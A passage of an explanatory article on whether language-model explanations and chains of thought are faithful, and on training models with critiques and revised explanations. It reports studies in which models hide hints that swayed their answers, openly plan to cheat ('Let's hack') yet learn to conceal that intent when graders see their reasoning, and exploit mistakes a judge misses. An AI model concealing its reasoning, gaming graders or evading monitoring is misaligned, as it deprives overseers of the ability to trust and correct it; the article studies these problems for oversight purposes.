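To measure faithfulness, Wang and Atanasova had GPT-4o insert a random adjective or adverb into each question, in 20 different ways. If an inserted word changes the model's answer, it must have influenced that answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. A program then searches the explanation for the exact word:

```
unfaithfulness = explanations that omit the inserted word
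               ÷ insertions that change the answer
```

They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks. The models had to pick the sentence that violates common sense, answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and decide whether one statement follows from another. These are the averages over all models and tasks:

| Explanation | Unfaithfulness |
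|---|---|
| First version | 54.81% |
| Most typical of 20 explanations, without rewriting | 49.74% |
| Rewritten after written critiques | 47.58% |
| Rewritten with words the model scored itself | 37.23% |
| Rewritten with words from integrated gradients | 36.30% |
| Rewritten with words from attention weights | 36.02% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, which brought the attention version to 38.48%. Written critiques, the feedback most like ordinary self-critique, were only about two points better than choosing the most typical of 20 explanations.

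The test can fail an explanation that gives the model's reason and pass one that doesn't. Suppose a model is asked whether "a man is performing" follows from "a man plays guitar on a stage". It answers yes, but changes its answer when "secretly" is added before "performing". For the new answer, the explanation "Nothing suggests that he is hiding it" gives the reason but fails because it doesn't contain "secretly". The explanation "He is secretly performing, but we don't know whether he has an audience" passes, although it gives a different reason.

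Wrongly passing explanations are a particular problem for SR-NLE, because the model is given a list of words to include and the test checks whether a word is included. Longer lists reduced measured unfaithfulness further, which would also happen if the model were simply mentioning more words. Because the self-scored lists worked, Wang and Atanasova conclude that models can identify what mattered to their answers. But a list of any five prominent words might have worked nearly as well, and none of the baselines used randomly chosen words. The rewritten explanations were also longer, which gives a word more chances to appear. Length can't fully explain the results, though, since written critiques led to the longest explanations but the smallest improvement.

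The results also cover only the 2% to 15% of insertions that changed an answer, depending on the model and task. The test can't detect influences other than the inserted word, such as the order of the answer options or an association from training.

Faithfulness and correctness can require opposite revisions. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should reveal the bad reason behind it, but a judge of correctness would reject that explanation and have it rewritten. Wrong answers were common on the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, which the Llama and Mistral models got right less than 60% of the time.

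### Answers fixed before the reasoning

SR-NLE explains answers the model has already given. A chain of thought comes before the answer, but the answer may already be determined before the model writes the first step. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers determined this early in five Gemma and Qwen models of up to nine billion parameters.

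The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, just before it began its reasoning. They averaged these over 500 training examples, separately for those where the model went on to answer "yes" and those where it answered "no":

```
w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"
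```

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction of w, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes". The researchers scored this prediction by the chance that a random "yes" case matches w better than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the five models, along with how much a chain of thought improved accuracy.

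| Task | Prediction before reasoning | Gain from reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Is something in this sentence out of its time? | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.748 | 9.7 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models usually worked out the logic puzzles while reasoning but often had an answer to the other questions before they began reasoning. The larger Gemma model doesn't entirely fit this pattern. It gained 24 points from reasoning on the logic puzzles, more than any other model, yet its answers to them were also the easiest to predict.

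Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models often followed it, which changed 52% to 78% of answers to the questions about anachronisms. So an early answer can still change if the written reasoning contradicts it.

Being able to predict an answer from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model has chosen it. For example, one question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the Second World War, and the activations could reflect that obvious clue even if the model hasn't decided on an answer. Cox and colleagues therefore tested whether they could change answers by adding or subtracting multiples of w while the model wrote its response. They compared the effect with that of equally large changes in unrelated directions.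 Changes along w flipped more answers in every combination of model and task.

A model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw, a shot in basketball, was plausible. It first said no. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In another case, a model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

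Another model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the faults in the reasoning behind a sample of 200 flipped answers. In 47 cases, like Messi's, a false claim supported the answer, and in 40, like the limes, the claims were true but didn't support it. The reasoning in 108 cases contained false claims and still didn't support the answer, so the changes probably also damaged the models' reasoning in general. The researchers also changed the activations while the model wrote its final answer, and acknowledge that this may have flipped some answers directly.

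The results were weaker for gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were harder to predict on three of the four tasks, and changes along w flipped barely more answers than unrelated changes did. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models determine their answers mostly during the chain of thought, but they tested only one such model.

Repairing either explanation could hide how the model reached its answer. In the limes example, the mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is a sign that something other than the stated reasoning determined the answer. A repair that added a reason for the answer would remove that sign. In the Messi example, the judge would catch the false claim, but a repair could keep the answer and support it with the claim that footballers sometimes play basketball for fun.

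### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

Researchers can also plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted the model as influenced if it switched to that option.

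Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
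| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models disclosed 69.7% of influential hints, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models and hints within one study than as a general rate of honesty.

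The results for the professor hint depend heavily on the definition. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may mention a hint only when checking its answer at the end, without having used it, so searching for mentions of the hint can be misleading. It also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

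Models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but the drop may also occur because short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

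The hints in Young's experiment were harmful, whereas the extra context in a repair is meant to help. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, a repaired explanation will seldom show that a critique or document led to the change.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

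A chain of thought can help people notice misbehaviour even if it leaves things out. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its reasoning models often openly stated plans to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack". But if training directly rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI wants to keep that reasoning informative for the people and programs that monitor it, whereas Aletheia's designers hid the working to get better verdicts.

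OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of *monitorability*, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. But it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

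Anthropic made similar mistakes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood is concerned that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before releasing a model.

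These precautions apply to rewards during training. A judge that only decides whether to rewrite an explanation doesn't change the model, so it can read the chain of thought without teaching the model to hide anything. But replacing that chain of thought with a tidier version still removes the evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### What to keep for an investigation

The pupil with the spoons is better off with the repaired explanation. A developer who wants to know why the model agreed with the teacher needs more:

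- the full prompt, including the teacher's opinion
- the first answer and the original reasoning
- the critique and the verdict
- any extra context the repair received
- every later version of the answer and explanation.

The critique belongs in the record because it may show why the repair left out a piece of evidence. If it read, "The teacher's opinion is irrelevant, so leave it out," the developer would know that the repair removed a possible cause of the answer. For the same reason, the program should store the original explanation where later steps can't overwrite it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for AI agents' transcripts, such as accounts where data can be written only once.

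The original reasoning may be unfaithful too, so the developer should rerun the question without the teacher's opinion, and then with the teacher saying "wood". If the answer changes to match the teacher's opinion each time, the opinion influenced it, whatever reasons the explanations give.

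## What happens when models are trained on revised explanations?

Checking and then revising explanations can also produce training data. A program runs both steps on a model's explanations for thousands of questions, and a filter discards any that still look wrong. Training on the rest makes a model more likely to write similar text. Mistakes matter more here than in ordinary use, because a false explanation that passes the filter can affect the model's answers to many other questions.

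A training example consists of an input, which the model receives, and a target, which it learns to write. One repair of the overnight-cooling story can become several different examples:

| Purpose | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Write good explanations | Question | Corrected explanation |
| Write critiques | Question, false explanation | Critique |
| Correct an existing mistake | Question, false explanation | Critique, corrected explanation |
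| Imitate the whole process | Question | False explanation, critique, corrected explanation |

When a model trains only on the question and the corrected explanation, nothing in its training data identifies overnight cooling as a mistake. Training it to imitate the whole process adds that information, but also teaches it to make the mistake before correcting it.

### The gold answer as a hint

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, works as follows:

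1. A model writes an explanation and an answer for each question.
2. The program keeps the explanations that led to the gold answer.
3. For each remaining question, the program adds the gold answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new explanation.
4. If the new explanation ends in the gold answer, the program adds it to the data but leaves out the hint.
5. The researchers train the original model on these examples, and the trained model starts again at step 1.

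The model learns only from the final text. On CommonSenseQA, a six-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% with this method, 68.8% without the hints, and 60.0% after training on answers without explanations. Without hints, the model would get no training examples for the questions it always fails.

But a hint makes the filter much weaker. Suppose a model writes 200 explanations for questions with four options. Half are sound and lead to the right option, and half are unsound and reach it a quarter of the time. The filter keeps 100 sound explanations and 25 unsound ones, so 20% of the data is unsound. If the prompt gives away the answer, all 200 can reach the right option and pass the filter, so 50% of the data is unsound. The real share could be higher, because the model gets hints on the questions it finds hardest.

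Giving the model the answer can also lead it to reason backwards. If it first says that the wooden spoon will feel colder and then receives the hint "metal", it can justify the new answer with a false explanation, such as overnight cooling. The training example then presents that explanation as the way to reach the right answer. As with polishing, it is probably safer to have the model derive each step from the question than justify the answer.

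### Revision without a critique

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, also dates from 2022, but it was designed to make responses less harmful. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each response according to a written principle, and revised it. After several rounds of criticism and revision, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on the requests and final responses, without the critiques or earlier drafts.

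The researchers also tried revision without a critique. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, although its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. This benefit is doubtful if the model would have made much the same revision without them.

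This fits Bilal and colleagues' finding that repeated rewriting accounted for most of their gain in mathematics. But a model can often make a response less harmful by declining the request, without finding a specific error, whereas it has to get the facts right to repair a false explanation.

### Critic-CoT

Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, trained a model both to criticise solutions step by step and to repair them from the first wrong step. The program used the gold answer to decide which critiques to keep:

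| First answer | Critique | Repaired answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Finds no error | None | Keep the critique |
| Right | Finds an error | None | Try another critique |
| Wrong | Finds no error | None | Try another critique |
| Wrong | Finds an error | Wrong | Try another critique and repair |
| Wrong | Finds an error | Right | Keep the critique and repair |

These rules handle the spoon explanation badly. "Metal" is the right answer, so the program would discard a critique that correctly rejects the overnight-cooling story. It would then try again, up to 16 times, and keep the first critique that accepts the story.

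Zheng and colleagues checked samples of the data by hand. Of 100 competition solutions with right answers, eight contained an error that the critique had missed. For solutions with wrong answers, the critique correctly identified the faulty step and the reason it was wrong in 85% of competition problems and 86% of school arithmetic problems. The other critiques misdiagnosed the error, even though the repair that followed reached the gold answer.

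GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first set of critiques. For competition problems, if the solution being critiqued was wrong, the prompt included a reference solution and a warning that there might be mistakes. Otherwise, the prompt included a note that the solution was right. GPT-4 Turbo then removed phrases such as "According to the reference" from its critiques, because the trained model would have no reference when in use.

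Without this clean-up, the model might learn to cite a reference that doesn't exist. But the clean-up also makes a comparison with the answer key look like independent checking. The trained model may learn to write "Step 4 is wrong" as confidently as a critic that had the key, with much less reason to be sure. The hand check for arithmetic, where the first critiques used no hints, gave similar results. This is mildly reassuring but not conclusive, because the problems also differed in difficulty.

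In the second stage, the trained model criticised its own solutions, and GPT-4 Turbo took over if that model failed 16 times. Zheng and colleagues then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on both sets of data. It learned to write critiques from solutions, and repairs from solutions and critiques, so its training included both the errors and the critiques.

| Method | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) |
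|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.6% | 50.4% |
| After training, one answer | 91.7% | 57.6% |
| After training, with repeated critique and repair | 93.3% | 57.8% |
| After training, vote over 96 answers | 94.8% | 64.6% |
| After training, vote over those the critic accepts | 95.4% | 66.6% |

On competition maths, nearly all of the gain in single-answer accuracy was present in the model's first answers, before any critique. Up to eight rounds of critique and repair then added one correct answer in 500, and the first round lowered accuracy to 53.4%. The critic was more useful for choosing which answers to count in a vote.

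When a model trained on repairs without critiques reviewed its own answers, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.2% on arithmetic and from 55.4% to 49.8% on competition maths. It had learned how to rewrite solutions but was still poor at recognising which ones needed rewriting.

To check whether the model had simply learned mathematics from GPT-4 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on GPT-4 Turbo's correct solutions. It reached only 90.7% and 48.0%. However, Critic-CoT had more than 15 times as many training examples as this set, which had one solution per problem, so some of Critic-CoT's advantage could come from the extra training data.

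### Training on the corrected text

Bhattacharyya, Riazi and Rooshenas (2025), in *Audited Reasoning Refinement*, separated repair from polishing. Their model had to find mistakes in students' database diagrams. The researchers had inserted the mistakes themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should report. The method has these steps:

1. The model, with 32 billion parameters, writes its reasoning about a diagram.
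2. GPT-4o removes false claims from the reasoning and adds mistakes that it missed. This continues for up to five rounds, or until the score for reported mistakes stops changing much.
3. GPT-4o polishes the text for coherence and readability. The program rejects a new version if the score for reported mistakes falls or the text reads no better.
4. The model trains on the refined reasoning.
5. Further training makes the refined reasoning more likely than what the model now writes by itself.

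The researchers then used much the same method on the feedback that students would read, but without the polishing. The model learns from the corrected text and, in the last step, from its own output as an example to avoid. It doesn't train on a critique explaining the difference. Training makes the model's own output less likely even if it is as good as the corrected text.

The training set had 450 diagrams from three databases, and the test set had 150 from a fourth. On mistakes in relationships among three kinds of record, the trained model scored 89 out of 100, compared with 82 for GPT-4o and 68 for the original model. The score combines the share of reported mistakes that are real with the share of real mistakes that the model reports. But GPT-4o both refined the training text and graded the test, so the trained model may have learned a style that GPT-4o tends to grade favorably. Zhou's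 experiments showed how training a model on a judge's verdicts can lead it to exploit the kinds of mistakes the judge misses.

Critique-GRPO also trains on corrected text, but it uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. In the latest version of the method, described in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model uses a critique to revise its answers in such cases.

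Suppose all four first answers score 0 and one revision scores 1. The average is 0.2, so the revision gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and each first answer gets −0.2. Training can now favour the revision over the first answers. The revision's training input contains the question but not the wrong answer or the critique, so the model learns to write the corrected solution as if it were a first attempt.

Zhang and colleagues found that the type of critique mattered. They gave critiques to a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, on questions it had failed in all four attempts. The model produced a correct revision for 7.1% of these questions when told only that its solution was wrong, 6.9% when also given the gold answer, and 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique. The gold-answer result is strange because the model could have copied the answer. Either it didn't use the answer or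 the count excluded copies.

The differences were smaller when training included these critiques. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Best reinforcement learning without critiques | 42.7% |
| With "this is wrong" | 44.6% |
| With the gold answer | 45.3% |
| With a step-by-step critique | 47.1% |

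Of the 4.4-point difference between the second and last rows, 3.1 points came from changing the training formula to give more weight to parts of a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write. Training on revisions without this change helped less.

The critic didn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% after training with its own critiques, compared with 64.5% for the best method without critiques.

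### Training on the critique

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained a model on critiques without corrected solutions. They collected 50,000 questions with answers of mixed quality from educational websites and had GPT-4o critique each answer. The model learned to write the critique when given the question and answer. They then tested it on solving new problems itself.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 37.8% to 57.1% after training on critiques. Training on GPT-4o's own answers to the questions gave 50.4%, so the gain didn't come only from having a strong teacher. Shorter critiques still gave 55.2%, so longer training text doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy was 52.0% when the weaker GPT-4o mini wrote the critiques.

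The critiques contained some errors, which the model may also have learned. A high score on new problems shows that the critiques were useful overall, but not that each one identified a real fault.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to critiques. They trained each of two models on critiques and, separately, on correct revisions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% with critiques and 35.2% with revisions, and Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% and 59.5%. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues used only about 4,000 training questions and some different test questions. But Wang and colleagues' result doesn't establish that critiques are generally better training text than corrections.

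### Leaving the mistake in view

*SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about images and then review its answers. The model first answered 10,000 questions and got about 30% right. A larger model, given the gold answers, then wrote a reflection on each response, shortening the reasoning if it was correct and repairing it if it was wrong.

The target text contains the first answer, the reflection and the gold answer, so the model learns from the error and the critique as well as the final text. The training formula as published also rewards the model for reproducing the wrong first answers. The larger model knew the gold answer when it wrote the reflections, so it could also have worked backwards from that answer.

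The second stage discourages mistakes through rewards. The model gets 0.5 for a right first answer, plus an amount that depends on what the reflection does:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first answer | Reward for the reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

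The method also gives smaller rewards for format and length. Without the reward for the first answer, the model could earn more by making a mistake and fixing it than by being right from the start. Wan and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy over ordinary reinforcement learning on several sets of image questions.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), published in August, describes a way to show a model mistakes without teaching it to make them. The model first trains to prefer correct steps to wrong ones. In the next stage, each example contains:

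```
input:     problem, correct steps so far, one wrong step
preferred: a signal that the last step is wrong, then the corrected step
rejected:  the next step if the model doesn't notice the mistake
```

The wrong step is only in the input, so training doesn't make the model more likely to produce it. In the basic variant, the critique only marks the step as wrong, without giving a reason. In a second variant, GPT-4o adds the reason, and the model learns from the error, the critique and the correction.

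The researchers tested both variants on seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the basic variant raised accuracy by 1.1 points on competition maths and 0.7 on school arithmetic. The variant with reasons raised it by 1.4 and 0.9 points. But training models to prefer correct steps, without training them in self-correction, already raised it by 0.9 and 0.3 points. Self-correction therefore added about half a point, even with a strong model's reasons.

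The study also found that a model can correct itself too often. Llama 3.1 8B flagged about half of its wrong steps after training with two earlier methods, but only about a third with the new ones. Yet the earlier methods lowered its accuracy on competition maths from 50.4% before training to below 49%, while the new methods raised it above 51%.

A successful correction can also contain a false critique. In one example, a trained model calculated that a custodian spent 250% of his working day cleaning classrooms. It flagged this result as impossible, but twice wrongly identified the multiplication by 100 as the error. Its third critique correctly identified that it had compared five days of cleaning with one day of work, and it reached the right answer of 50%. A filter that checks only the final answer would accept the whole response, including the two false critiques.

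### When explanations make training worse

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested whether training data should include explanations. They trained two versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 18 tasks. One learned to write only the answer, and the other learned to write an explanation first, using examples written by GPT-3.5. The researchers kept only the explanations that led to the right answer.

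Explanations greatly improved accuracy in arithmetic but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with meaningless filler of the same length. The drops in accuracy disappeared, so the content of the explanations had caused them.

They then examined 100 questions that the model got wrong only when it had trained on explanations. In 57 cases, the reasoning was illogical, and in another 18 it missed the point. For example, the model classed a story about a computer company's postponed conference as business news because it focused on the company's decision. The expected label was science and technology. In 23 cases, the explanation merely restated the question.

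Calibration improved more often than accuracy. The researchers measured confidence by how many of ten sampled answers agreed. On 12 of the 18 tasks, the model trained on explanations had a lower calibration error than the model trained only on answers. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.51 after training on answers and 0.06 after training on explanations.

The improvement in calibration correlated strongly with the change in accuracy (0.97), and calibration worsened on the tasks where accuracy fell most. As with Zong and colleagues' models, the extra right answers alone could have lowered the calibration error, so the study doesn't show that explanations train a model to estimate its own uncertainty.

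Llama 2 is an old model, and nobody had judged or repaired the explanations beyond checking their answers. Better explanations might do less harm, but a developer should still compare training on them with training on answers alone for each task.

### What to keep in the data

A training example can be short, but the record behind it should show how the correction came about. For the spoons, it could read:

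```
question:    Which spoon will feel colder in the morning?
original:    Metal. "Metal loses more heat overnight than wood ..."
verdict:     answer right, explanation wrong
judge:       same model, first attempt, no gold answer in prompt
correction:  Metal. "Both spoons are at 20 °C ... metal draws heat
             from your hand faster than wood does ..."
source:      thermometer for the temperatures,
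             model's memory for the part about conduction
doubt:       no outside check of the part about conduction
```

A developer who keeps the original explanation can later use it to build examples that train a model to criticise or correct, and can check whether the repair changed anything that was already right. The verdict should record the answer and the explanation separately, because Critic-CoT's rules treat a right answer as proof of sound reasoning. It should also include the number of attempts, because a critique that accepts a solution after 15 others have rejected it is weak evidence that the solution is sound.

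The source of a correction matters most when the critic's prompt contained a gold answer or a reference solution. Once a program has removed "According to the reference", only a record of the source can show that the critic had help. With that record, a developer could train one model with the examples where the critic had help and another without them, then measure how much those examples improve or harm the model. Zheng and colleagues removed whole types and stages of data in their tests, so their results can't isolate the effect of giving the critic a reference.

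A model learns to express doubt about a claim only if the corrected explanation it is trained on expresses that doubt. If a claim is marked as unchecked in the record but stated as fact in the explanation, the model learns to state it as fact. To prevent this, the developer can check the claim, leave it out, or keep a word such as "probably" in the explanation.
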